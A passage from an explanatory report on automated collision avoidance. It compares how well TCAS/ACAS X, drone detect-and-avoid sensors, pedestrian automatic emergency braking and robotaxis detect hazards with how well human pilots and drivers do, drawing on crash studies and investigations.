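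| 6 | The instructor pilot asks the pilot flying to move left |
| 1 | The airliner's crew see the helicopter and begin to pull up |
| 0 | The aircraft collide about 278 feet above sea level |

When the instructor pilot first reported the airliner in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five aircraft approaching from the south. Its lights would have been visible among those of the other four, and the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. The crew had missed the information that it was circling to another runway, so they did not expect it to cross their path, which affected where they looked. They were also using night vision goggles against a background of city lights.

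The airliner's pilots had even less chance of seeing the helicopter. It was hard to make out against the same lights and, like most aircraft on a collision course, it barely moved in their view. The pilots were also busy flying a turning approach at low altitude, and the controller had not told them about the helicopter.

TCAS II detected the conflict and gave a warning when the aircraft were about 1 nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. It could not go on to issue an instruction because the airliner was 448 feet above the surface, below the 900-foot limit. The warning left about 20 seconds. If the FAA's 12.5-second estimate is right, the pilots had at most 7.5 seconds to find the helicopter before they needed to start responding. The spoken warning, "Traffic, traffic", did not include a direction. The pilots did not discuss it, and the flight data do not show whether the display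 gave the helicopter's bearing.

The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. Its crew carried tablets that could have shown the airliner and sounded an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes. The alert could not play through their helmets, and the helicopter's noise would have drowned it out.

The helicopter's transponder answered queries, which is how TCAS II detected it, but incorrect settings prevented it from broadcasting by ADS-B Out. The NTSB found that this fault did not affect the information the airliner's crew received, because the airliner had no ADS-B In receiver. A working ADS-B Out broadcast would not have improved the controller's information either.

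The tower's conflict alert also depended on a person to act on it. The controller asked the helicopter crew a question but did not issue a safety alert to either crew. In all three cases, equipment could detect the danger, but people who were busy, misinformed or unable to hear the equipment had to judge the danger or choose a response.

Investigators then simulated the accident with other equipment. Wagner reported the results for ACAS X:

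| Change in equipment | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa in the airliner, with the existing altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier; still no instruction |
| ACAS Xa in the airliner, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision falls by more than 90 per cent |
| Developmental ACAS Xr in the helicopter, with no change to the airliner's TCAS II limits | Risk of a near mid-air collision falls by more than 50 per cent |

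The reductions correspond to risk ratios below 0.1 and below 0.5. They apply to the circumstances of this accident, so they do not show how well either system would perform in an average encounter. The first two rows are still useful to compare. Even with better software and an earlier warning, the airliner's pilots would have had to find a dark helicopter among city lights. If they had received an instruction, they would have known what to do before they saw it.

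Lowering the limit could bring back unnecessary instructions when pilots have the least room to manoeuvre. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first evaluate whether lower limits would be safe. It also proposed requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a press summary, states that a collision avoidance system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Wagner's presentation gives about 28 seconds for ACAS Xa. The figures probably describe different equipment, since the investigators simulated ADS-B In displays separately from ACAS X. An ADS-B In display could have shown the helicopter even though it was not broadcasting, because ground stations can relay the positions of aircraft that radar has found.

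The NTSB considered missing technology only a contributing factor. It attributed the probable cause mainly to the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and relied too heavily on visual separation. The NTSB also listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear visually, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, which resulted in the helicopter flying above the maximum height for its route.

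### How drones find other aircraft

Small drones commonly fly below 400 feet, where TCAS II does not give instructions for avoiding traffic. Developers are working on a version of ACAS X for small drones, but FAA officials told GAO that adapting the technology for flights out of the operator's sight was at an early stage.

For now, operators mostly rely on ADS-B In to detect other aircraft. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and most used ADS-B In for this purpose. One operator said its drones could detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. At 3 nautical miles, an aircraft flying at 120 knots is 90 seconds from the drone, more than twice the 41 seconds that crews in ASSURE's observer tests needed for a complete response.

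Reception is less reliable at low altitude because hills block the signal. Heavy traffic can saturate the frequency, and jammed or falsified satellite signals can corrupt the positions that aircraft broadcast. The most serious limitation is that some aircraft do not broadcast. These include the gliders and crop dusters that the rules exempt, as well as military and police aircraft, which the FAA can authorise to switch off their broadcasts during sensitive missions.

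To find these aircraft, a drone needs a sensor that detects the aircraft itself. Cameras on the drone or on a tripod on the ground can cover all directions, but doing so in enough detail requires high resolution. A light aircraft's fuselage, 1.5 metres wide from the front, spans about 1.4 arc-minutes at 2 nautical miles. A full circle contains 21,600 arc-minutes, so a camera system would need about 21,600 pixels around the horizon for the fuselage to be one or two pixels wide. This helps explain why some systems use several cameras. One manufacturer told GAO that cameras can be better than a visual observer at detecting aircraft that are hard to see. This is plausible because cameras are not subject to lapses of attention, but a manufacturer's opinion is weak evidence.

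Acoustic systems use sensitive microphones and compare what they pick up with a library of engine and propeller sounds. They can work when an aircraft is hidden from a camera, but they give only its general direction and work best in quiet, remote places. The direction is also slightly out of date because sound takes more than 5 seconds to travel 1 nautical mile, and an aircraft at 120 knots moves about 1,100 feet in that time.

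Ground-based radar sends out a radio signal and detects the reflection, so it needs no cooperation from the aircraft. A police or rescue organisation told GAO that its radar can run all day and works better than a camera at night. But ground-based radar can have a short range and is difficult to move, so it suits a drone that always works over the same area better than one that follows a power line for many miles.

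With two types of sensor, one can check the other for false tracks, such as birds or road noise. If one of the two is ADS-B In, however, the check fails for the most important group of aircraft, those that do not broadcast their position. An object detected by a camera but not by the receiver may be a bird or a glider without a transmitter. An operator who ignored every unconfirmed detection would miss the aircraft that only the camera can detect.

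A calculation with invented traffic shows how much the non-cooperative aircraft matter. Suppose that 75 per cent of potential near mid-air collisions involve aircraft that broadcast, and that the drone's receiver achieves a risk ratio of 0.18 against them. With no other sensor, the ratio for the remaining 25 per cent is 1:

*overall risk ratio = 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.385*

Almost two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the quarter of encounters that the receiver cannot detect. A perfect receiver would reduce the overall ratio only to 0.25. Adding a second sensor with a ratio of 0.30 against non-cooperative aircraft would reduce the overall ratio to 0.21.

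General aviation groups told GAO that the safest arrangement is ADS-B In plus another sensor. FAA officials said the second sensor would also provide a backup if the first failed. Drone companies were more concerned about the extra weight. GAO based its account on interviews with about two dozen organisations and warned that their views do not represent the whole industry. The account is therefore better evidence of the problems operators encounter than of how often sensors fail.

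Another solution is to make more aircraft broadcast their positions. In May and June 2024, the FAA tested portable ADS-B devices, which could be cheaper and would not need an aircraft's electrical system. The Department of Transportation reported in August 2025 that the device's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure all weaken the signal, and that the losses can multiply. If each factor halved the signal's power, for example, only an eighth would remain. Because signal power falls with the square of distance, a device with a normal range of 8 miles would then reach less than 3. A drone operator who assumed the normal range would overestimate the time available by a factor of nearly three.

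Even if drones had better receivers, crewed aircraft would still be unable to detect most drones. American rules generally bar small drones from using ADS-B Out, partly because large numbers of them could overload the frequency. Drones do broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but it is meant to let the police find an operator, and its range varies greatly between devices.

The FAA wants a system in which drones and other aircraft exchange positions. GAO found that the FAA had not set technical milestones or said who would develop each part of the system, and recommended that it do both. The Department of Transportation agreed. Until such a system exists, drones and their operators have to do nearly all the work of avoiding collisions with other aircraft.

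### The drone standard and the pilots it is meant to match

ASTM International, an organisation that publishes technical standards, sets maximum risk ratios for drone detect and avoid systems in its standard F3442. ASSURE lists the limits:

| Other aircraft | Near mid-air collision | Loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts by ADS-B Out | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Does not broadcast, or has only a transponder | 0.30 | 0.50 |

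The helicopter in Washington would have belonged in the second row. It replied to queries, but a drone with only an ADS-B In receiver would not have detected it unless a ground station relayed its position.

Industry experts chose the limits with the help of academic studies of collision risk. They did not use measurements of how well pilots see other aircraft, although the FAA requires drones to be at least as safe as crewed aviation. ASSURE's flight tests in projects A23 and A65 supplied some of those measurements, and its simulations converted them into risk ratios.

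The ASSURE team took simulated encounters from a model that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory had built from real low-altitude traffic. For each hundredth of a second, the computer used the visual acquisition model to calculate the pilot's chance of seeing the other aircraft, then used a random number to determine whether the pilot saw it. If so, the pilot turned after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds, either at the standard rate of 3 degrees per second or up to three times as fast. Otherwise, the aircraft stayed on its original path.

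The results below are for two Cessna 172s, with the A65 value of 2,859 for the pilots' attentiveness, β, unless the table gives another value:

| Case | Near mid-air collision | Loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM limit for a non-broadcasting aircraft | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One pilot looks out; 12-second delay, standard turn | 0.775 | 0.817 |
| Two pilots look out; 12-second delay, standard turn | 0.584 | 0.650 |
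| One pilot; 3-second delay, triple-rate turn | 0.503 | 0.631 |
| Two pilots; 3-second delay, triple-rate turn | 0.247 | 0.396 |
| Two pilots; 6-second delay, triple-rate turn | 0.297 | 0.481 |
| Two pilots with a β of 4,081; 6-second delay, standard turn | 0.309 | 0.529 |

A drone that only just meets the ASTM limit does much better than one pilot in every case in the table, but most drone flights should be compared with two pilots. When two light aircraft meet, either pilot can prevent the collision. If each fails 77.5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail about 60 per cent of the time, close to the simulated 0.584. When a light aircraft meets a drone, the pilot will probably not see it, so the drone has to match the combined performance of two pilots to keep the encounter as safe as one between two crewed aircraft. In the simulations with an 18-foot drone,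 a pilot with a 12-second delay and a standard turn had a risk ratio of 0.931, and most small drones are harder to see.

Whether the limit of 0.30 achieves this depends on the assumptions about those pilots. If the pilots' delay is 12 seconds, which is close to the FAA's estimate, a drone at the limit would have about half as many near mid-air collisions as the two pilots. If their delay is 3 seconds and they make a triple-rate turn, the drone would have about a fifth more than the pilots.

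ASSURE concluded that its results support the ASTM limits, citing the last two rows of the table. Both rows assume that the pilots have a delay of only 6 seconds. One also assumes a triple-rate turn, which at 100 knots requires about 40 degrees of bank, compared with 15 for a standard turn. ASSURE acknowledged that such a turn would be excessive for staying well clear. It described the assumptions as conservative because better pilot performance sets a higher standard for the drone. The assumptions are reasonable for setting a safety requirement, but they do not represent an ordinary pair of pilots. Under more ordinary assumptions, the ASTM limit requires better performance than human pilots achieve.

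A different value of β could reverse that conclusion. With a 6-second delay and a standard turn, increasing β from 2,859 to 4,081 reduced the two pilots' ratio from 0.444 to 0.309. ASSURE's earlier estimate of β was 7,438, which would reduce the ratio further. Because estimates of β vary widely, the simulations cannot show precisely how much better or worse a drone at the limit would be than two pilots.

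The results also seem to come from fewer encounters than ASSURE states. ASSURE attributes them to a set of 10,000 encounters, 2,709 of which would become near mid-air collisions if nobody reacted. But every near mid-air collision ratio in the results is a multiple of 1/320 after rounding. ASSURE also used a smaller set of 100 encounters, each simulated ten times, in which 32 encounters became near mid-air collisions. That set would produce this pattern. If the results came from it, small differences between the ratios mean little. For example, a single pilot with a standard turn did slightly worse with a 9-second delay than with a 12-second delay (0.781 and 0.775), probably by chance.

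Equal risk ratios could also lead to different numbers of collisions, because the chance that a near mid-air collision ends in contact depends on the size of the aircraft. Studies of light aircraft typically assume that one in ten does. ASSURE cites a Lincoln Laboratory estimate of 0.06 to 0.1 per cent for a light aircraft and a fixed-wing drone, which has smaller wings. If the two figures are comparable, a near mid-air collision with a drone is at least 100 times less likely to end in contact. A drone could then have a worse risk ratio than two pilots and still collide with fewer aircraft, as long as it did not have far more encounters.

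In project A46, crews assisted by observers had ratios of 0.41 for near mid-air collisions and 0.85 for loss of well clear. An automated system with the same ratios would fail the ASTM limits for both outcomes, yet European guidance accepts observers as adequate.

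## Automated braking and pedestrian detection on the road

Most of the drone equipment described so far warns a pilot, who then has to move the drone. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car itself, because a car is often too close to a pedestrian for its driver to respond to a warning in time. TRL, a British transport research company, describes AEB as a driver aid that applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not acted. In an ordinary car, AEB therefore backs up a person who should already be watching the road, while a car with nobody at the wheel has to rely entirely on automated detection.

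### From sensor data to a braking command

Designs differ between manufacturers, but a typical system with a camera and a radar works in six steps:

1. The camera records the road ahead, and software trained on labelled pictures marks the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in each image.
2. The radar measures an object's distance from the delay of the echo, and its closing speed from the change in frequency.
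3. The software matches new detections to earlier ones. The result is a track, which is a record of where one object has been and how fast it is moving. Stray reflections rarely form a consistent track, so waiting for several detections removes many false ones but costs a fraction of a second.
4. It projects the track and the car's own path forward to see whether they will meet.
5. If they will, it calculates the time to collision and how hard the car would have to brake.
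6. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not respond in time. It keeps updating the track and can release the brakes if the path clears.

The time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, the same basic estimate that TCAS II uses. For an object that is stationary or crossing the road, the braking needed to stop in time is also simple to calculate:

*deceleration needed = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)*

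A car at 40 km/h travels 11.1 metres per second. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds and the car must slow at 3.1 m/s² to stop in time. At 10 metres, it has 0.9 seconds and must slow at 6.2 m/s².

The next example compares a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds with a system that starts after 0.3 seconds. Both brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

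| | Response after 1.5 seconds | Response after 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 16.7 m | 3.3 m |
| Braking distance | 8.8 m | 8.8 m |
| Total stopping distance | 25.5 m | 12.2 m |
| Pedestrian 20 m ahead | Hit at 32 km/h | Car stops about 8 m short |
| Pedestrian 12 m ahead | Hit at 40 km/h | Hit at about 5 km/h |

The faster response halves the stopping distance with the same brakes. But this depends on the software recognising the danger as soon as the pedestrian appears, which is often impossible. To stop in 12.2 metres, the system must commit to braking about 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second is then 1.5 metres from the point of impact and may be about to stop at the kerb, as most people do. At 80 km/h, the system must commit 1.9 seconds ahead, when the pedestrian is 2.6 metres from that point. A designer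 who wants earlier braking at higher speeds therefore has to accept more braking for people who would not have stepped out.

### What crash records show

The largest study of automatic emergency braking (AEB) comes from PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and the US regulator NHTSA. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police records from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 49 per cent less often than cars without it. Cars whose AEB could also detect pedestrians hit pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles only 8.5 per cent less often.

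Police records do not say how far each car travelled, so researchers need another way to account for exposure. They usually compare the crashes that AEB should prevent with crashes it should not affect, such as those in which another driver hits the car from behind. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, used this method on Swedish data:

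| | Hit a pedestrian | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with pedestrian AEB | 438 | 1,361 | 0.322 |
| Cars without it | 1,690 | 4,206 | 0.402 |

Dividing 0.322 by 0.402 gives a risk ratio of 0.80, or 20 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The Swedish calculation does not adjust for differences between the two groups of cars, such as their age and who drives them. Adjusting for such differences can change the result a great deal. In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), an earlier report on largely the same data, the raw counts imply a reduction in pedestrian crashes of about 26 per cent. The estimate fell to 9 per cent after PARTS adjusted for the driver, the conditions and the car's model year. New cars crash less for many reasons, and PARTS took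 an extra step to avoid attributing the whole difference to AEB. If that correction was too strong, the 9 per cent estimate is too low.

Other studies fall between these results or above them. *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking (PAEB)* (Keall and Newstead, 2026) used Australian and New Zealand crashes and did adjust for such differences. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) summarised an American study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The newest large comparison comes from a long collaboration between the University of Michigan's transport institute (UMTRI) and General Motors (GM). UMTRI (2026) described the study as the eighth in a series. According to GM, it covered about 12 million GM vehicles and more than 700,000 crashes. Auto Dealer Today reported its main results.

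| Study | Vehicles | Rear-end crashes | Pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS | Nine makers, 2015–2023 models | 49% fewer (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% fewer (3.6 to 13.2), including cyclists |
| Keall and Newstead | Crashes of 2016–2023 | Not a main result | 17% fewer (5 to 27), including cyclists |
| Amin and colleagues | 2012–2022 models | Used for comparison | 20% fewer (10 to 30) |
| IIHS | Several makers, before 2022 | Not studied | 27% fewer |
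| UMTRI and GM | GM, 2020–2024 models | 57% fewer with injuries | 35% fewer with injuries |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The three intervals for pedestrian crashes overlap only between about 10 and 13 per cent, so a reduction of that size would fit all three studies, although the true effect may differ between countries and generations of AEB. The GM vehicles are newer, which may explain part of their better result, but the manufacturer also took part in the study. The results all show that AEB prevents a much larger share of rear-end crashes, where the hazard is a large metal object moving in the same direction, than of pedestrian crashes.

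Keall and Newstead also found no benefit to pedestrians or cyclists from AEB without pedestrian detection. This supports their method, because if people who drive cars with AEB were simply safer drivers, these systems would probably have appeared to help too.

AEB has become better at preventing rear-end crashes. PARTS measured a 46 per cent reduction in these crashes for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023. Across all model years, the reduction was 55 per cent for rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but only 42 per cent for those with fatal or serious injuries. PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers account for some of the gap. It could not tell whether drivers had switched AEB off, so its figures describe cars equipped with AEB, whether or not it was switched on.

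Insurance records give a broader measure because they include crashes that nobody reported to the police. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), Mazdas with AEB alone had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9 per cent fewer for injuries to other people. These reductions are smaller than those for rear-end crashes because the claims also cover crashes that AEB cannot prevent, such as reversing into a parked car. Mazdas with the fullest set of features, including pedestrian detection and automatic braking in reverse, had 39 per cent fewer property claims. Those cars also had a newer version of AEB, so this reduction cannot be attributed to the extra features alone.

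### Little sign of softer impacts

Amin and colleagues studied hospital records of 713 pedestrians and found that people hit by cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) had serious injuries about as often as people hit by other cars. Even when a car brakes too late to avoid a pedestrian, it should hit them more slowly, so the researchers suggest that the systems either avoided the crash completely or did not brake at all.

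Another possible explanation is that AEB prevents mainly low-speed crashes. This would remove minor injuries from the records and make the remaining crashes look worse on average, which could hide a real reduction in their severity. Even so, the overall result is far below the 84 to 87 per cent reduction in pedestrian deaths predicted by earlier simulations that Amin and colleagues cite.

All these studies compare drivers with AEB to drivers without it. A pedestrian risk ratio of 0.8 or 0.9 therefore measures what AEB adds to human monitoring. It does not show how well AEB would work alone, because in most encounters the driver brakes first and AEB never activates.

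### Darkness, clothing and children

In the 2022 IIHS study, the 27 per cent reduction disappeared at night on roads without streetlights. CHOP, a children's hospital research group, noted that there was also no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. Pedestrians are hardest for drivers to see on unlit roads at night, and most likely to die if hit on high-speed roads.

Later evidence is more mixed. For darkness, Amin and colleagues estimated a 17 per cent reduction, with a margin of 18 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Keall and Newstead estimated a larger benefit at night than by day, and acknowledged that other studies disagree. PARTS had too few pedestrian crashes to test the effect of light. The studies may disagree partly because they define darkness differently. The Swedish figures include lit streets after sunset, whereas IIHS found no benefit specifically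 on unlit roads. Newer systems may also detect pedestrians better in the dark.

Track tests support the second explanation. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports the first night tests by IIHS. At test speeds of up to 25 mph, most cars in the second-best rating group avoided a dummy crossing the road when they used high beams, but struggled when they used low beams. At 37 mph, none of them avoided a dummy at the roadside. The cameras needed light, so the braking system was limited by the quality of the headlights.

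The American motoring organisation AAA later tested cars from model years 2024 and 2025. AAA's *Full Report* (2025) describes a closed course on which each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing at a right angle. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of night tests, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests. They still hit it in the other 40 per cent, even though the speed was moderate and the dummy crossed an empty road predictably.

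High-visibility clothing caused an unexpected problem in AAA's tests. When the dummy wore the reflective clothing that roadside workers wear, the effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, had already varied clothing and road lighting in tests for IIHS. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concluded that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may make them invisible to some systems. Reflective strips might break up the human outline that the software has learned to recognise, but this is only a guess. A watchful driver has a real advantage over the sensor here, which matters because roadside workers are among the people most exposed to passing cars.

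There is less evidence on children. *Estimated Injury Risk for Child, Teen, and Adult Pedestrians Struck by Vehicles*, a project outline from the child injury prevention centre CChIPS, states that earlier research found children hard to detect and avoid. Children are smaller, can be hidden behind a parked car and may run instead of walk. AAA used an adult-sized dummy, so its tests did not cover any of these difficulties.

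### False braking

Amin and colleagues suspect that the benefit for pedestrians is modest partly because manufacturers, fearing false braking, may set the threshold for braking too high. Drivers may switch the system off after several sudden stops for no reason.

The rate of false braking is uncertain. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 1.7 million Hondas after owners complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. Such complaints show that false braking happens but cannot establish how often, because many drivers never complain and some who do may have missed a real hazard that the car detected.

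The crash studies could also miss some of the harm from sudden braking. They use cars hit from behind as the comparison group and assume that AEB does not affect such crashes. If sudden braking causes more of them, the comparison group grows and AEB looks better than it is. In the Swedish data, if AEB made a car 5 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction in pedestrian crashes would be 16 per cent instead of 20. The error is small unless false braking is common, but the method cannot measure it.

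### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The software controls the whole trip, so it can slow the car well before an emergency, while automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually brakes only after one has begun.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the steering wheel. It compares the rates of 11 types of crash with human benchmarks built from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* listed the main results: 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, 96 per cent fewer at intersections, and 85 per cent fewer involving suspected serious injuries.

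The 85 per cent reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's safety site gives a human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 12 in 56.7 million miles. The reduction leaves about 2. With a count that low, chance could change the result considerably, and the true reduction could be anywhere between about 40 and 98 per cent.

Data from more miles have narrowed the range of plausible reductions. EVwire relayed company figures for 220 million miles up to March 2026, which show 94 per cent fewer serious crashes, or 45 fewer than expected. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 48, and a plausible reduction of 82 to 99 per cent. The figures have not been peer reviewed, and the calculation assumes the human benchmark is exact.

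The comparison between Waymo and human drivers is not exact. Waymo's own benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the result depends on matching each mile to the right kind of street. People also fail to report many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and biases the comparison against Waymo.

In July 2026, IIHS published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile and ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often (Streetsblog USA, 2026). For crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, perhaps because police there record crashes differently. Waymo's and IIHS's findings on injuries agree, so a large benefit is likely, but the San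 Francisco result is a reason not to treat any single percentage as precise.

Streetsblog USA's main criticism is that human drivers are far too low a benchmark. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, and many cars without AEB. As a rough estimate from PARTS's results, if a human-driven fleet with no AEB were fully equipped and its rear-end crashes fell by 49 per cent, Waymo's advantage in those crashes would shrink from 91 to about 82 per cent. Better equipment would therefore close only a small part of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers might close more, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

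The crash rates also do not isolate the effect of hazard detection. Waymo's cars may have fewer crashes partly because they keep to speed limits, leave longer gaps or choose easier routes. Pedestrians benefit whatever the cause, but the results are evidence for the safety of the complete vehicle and do not show whether its detection system alone could replace a watching person.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

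Fatal crashes matter most, but they are too rare for a firm comparison. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported NHTSA's estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2025. At that rate, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would cause an average of 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, but it would still have a 9 per cent chance of causing none.

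The fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Even this would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than average. If its true death rate were half the human rate, researchers would need about 1.1 billion miles of data, with around 6 deaths compared with 12 expected at the human rate, to reasonably rule out an equal rate. At the 4 million miles a week that EVwire reports for Waymo, the fleet would need about four more years to reach 1.1 billion miles.

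By then, the software would have changed many times, so the total would mix the records of different versions. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more people in cars, and roads with hardly any pedestrians. To count fairly, researchers must also decide how to treat deaths for which the robotaxi was not responsible, such as when a speeding driver hits a robotaxi stopped at a red light. With only two or three deaths, one such decision could greatly change the result.

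Analysts therefore use serious injuries as a substitute for deaths. This is reasonable as long as the automation reduces both in similar proportions, but AEB works less well in the most severe rear-end crashes, so the proportions can differ.

### When detection or response failed

A system with a low average failure rate can still fail in ways that an ordinary driver would easily have avoided. In the Tempe crash, the car's software detected a pedestrian but failed to predict her path. The cases since then involved failures at steps other than path prediction.

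On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver of the first car fled. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 cars.

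A safety driver in the robotaxi might not have prevented the first impact, since the woman landed in front of the car with very little warning. The driver's best chance would have been to slow down earlier, on seeing her in the next lane. After the impact, though, the driver would almost certainly have known that the car had hit a person, and would have kept it still instead of dragging her. Cruise's sensors and brakes had worked, but the software did not correctly determine what had just happened.

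In the second case, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl on her way to an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarised the NTSB's preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed quickly between that car and the one in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

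*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's defence that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 m/s², the car would have needed to start braking only about 0.3 seconds before the driver to produce that difference. A lead that small is plausible, so a safety driver who began to react when the girl appeared would probably not have prevented the collision.

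But Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver would also have started at 17 mph. A queue of cars, other children and a crossing guard were all visible before the girl. On the same assumptions, a driver who had already slowed to about 13 mph in response to them could have stopped in time, even if they braked as late as the driver in Waymo's model. It is unknown whether a typical driver would have slowed down. NHTSA's investigation covers a similar question about the software, which is how the car is supposed to behave near schools at the start and end of the day.

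Waymo's cars have had a more persistent problem with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. By late January 2026, schools in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars passing such buses, and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad. Waymo had updated its software in November and issued a recall in December. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reported at least four more violations after the update.

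In Austin on 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A person in the driver's seat would have had a much better view and several seconds to use it, but might still not have stopped. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo.

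In most of the other school bus cases, an attentive safety driver could plausibly have prevented the violation, because a large, stationary bus covered in flashing lights is easy to see in time to react. Waymo says that its cars pass thousands of school buses safely each week, that none of these incidents led to a collision, and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. That total doesn't show which is safer, because there are far more human drivers than Waymos. Comparing violations per stopped bus encountered would be more useful.

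Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had opened a query into whether the recall of 2,895 vehicles had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quoted a filing in which the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. The fault therefore survived an attempt to remove it. This doesn't rule out an improvement, because NHTSA began its investigation only in October 2025 and most of the period it examined came after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Every car in a fleet that shares one program may repeat a mistake until a fix works, though a working fix can correct every car at once.

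## Automatic protection around industrial robots, mine trucks and trains

Operators of factories, mines and railways can decide who comes near their machines, unlike Waymo, whose cars must respond to anyone who steps into the road. These operators can therefore use simpler detection and stop a machine whenever someone gets too close. These safeguards work without a person keeping watch, although rules for ships and farm tractors still rely heavily on a human lookout or driver.

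### Fences, light curtains and protective stops

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that welds, lifts or packs. It repeats its program even if somebody is in the way, so the traditional safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens. A light curtain replaces the fence with a row of light beams and stops the robot when something breaks one. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) describes scanners that monitor two zones around a robot. Anything in the outer zone can slow the robot, and anything in the inner zone stops it.

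None of this equipment has to recognise a person or predict a path. A misplaced trolley stops production just as a worker's leg would, but the false alarm only causes a delay, because a stationary robot is usually harmless. Designers can therefore reduce the risk of missing a person by accepting far more false alarms than they could in a car.

A safeguard triggers a protective stop, while an emergency stop needs a person to notice the danger and press a button. Both appear in ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for robot workplaces (ISO, 2025). It applies only where employers exclude the public or restrict their access, and where the people nearby are working adults. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, EU authorities have recognised the European version since 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it are presumed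 to meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

### Keeping a moving robot at a distance

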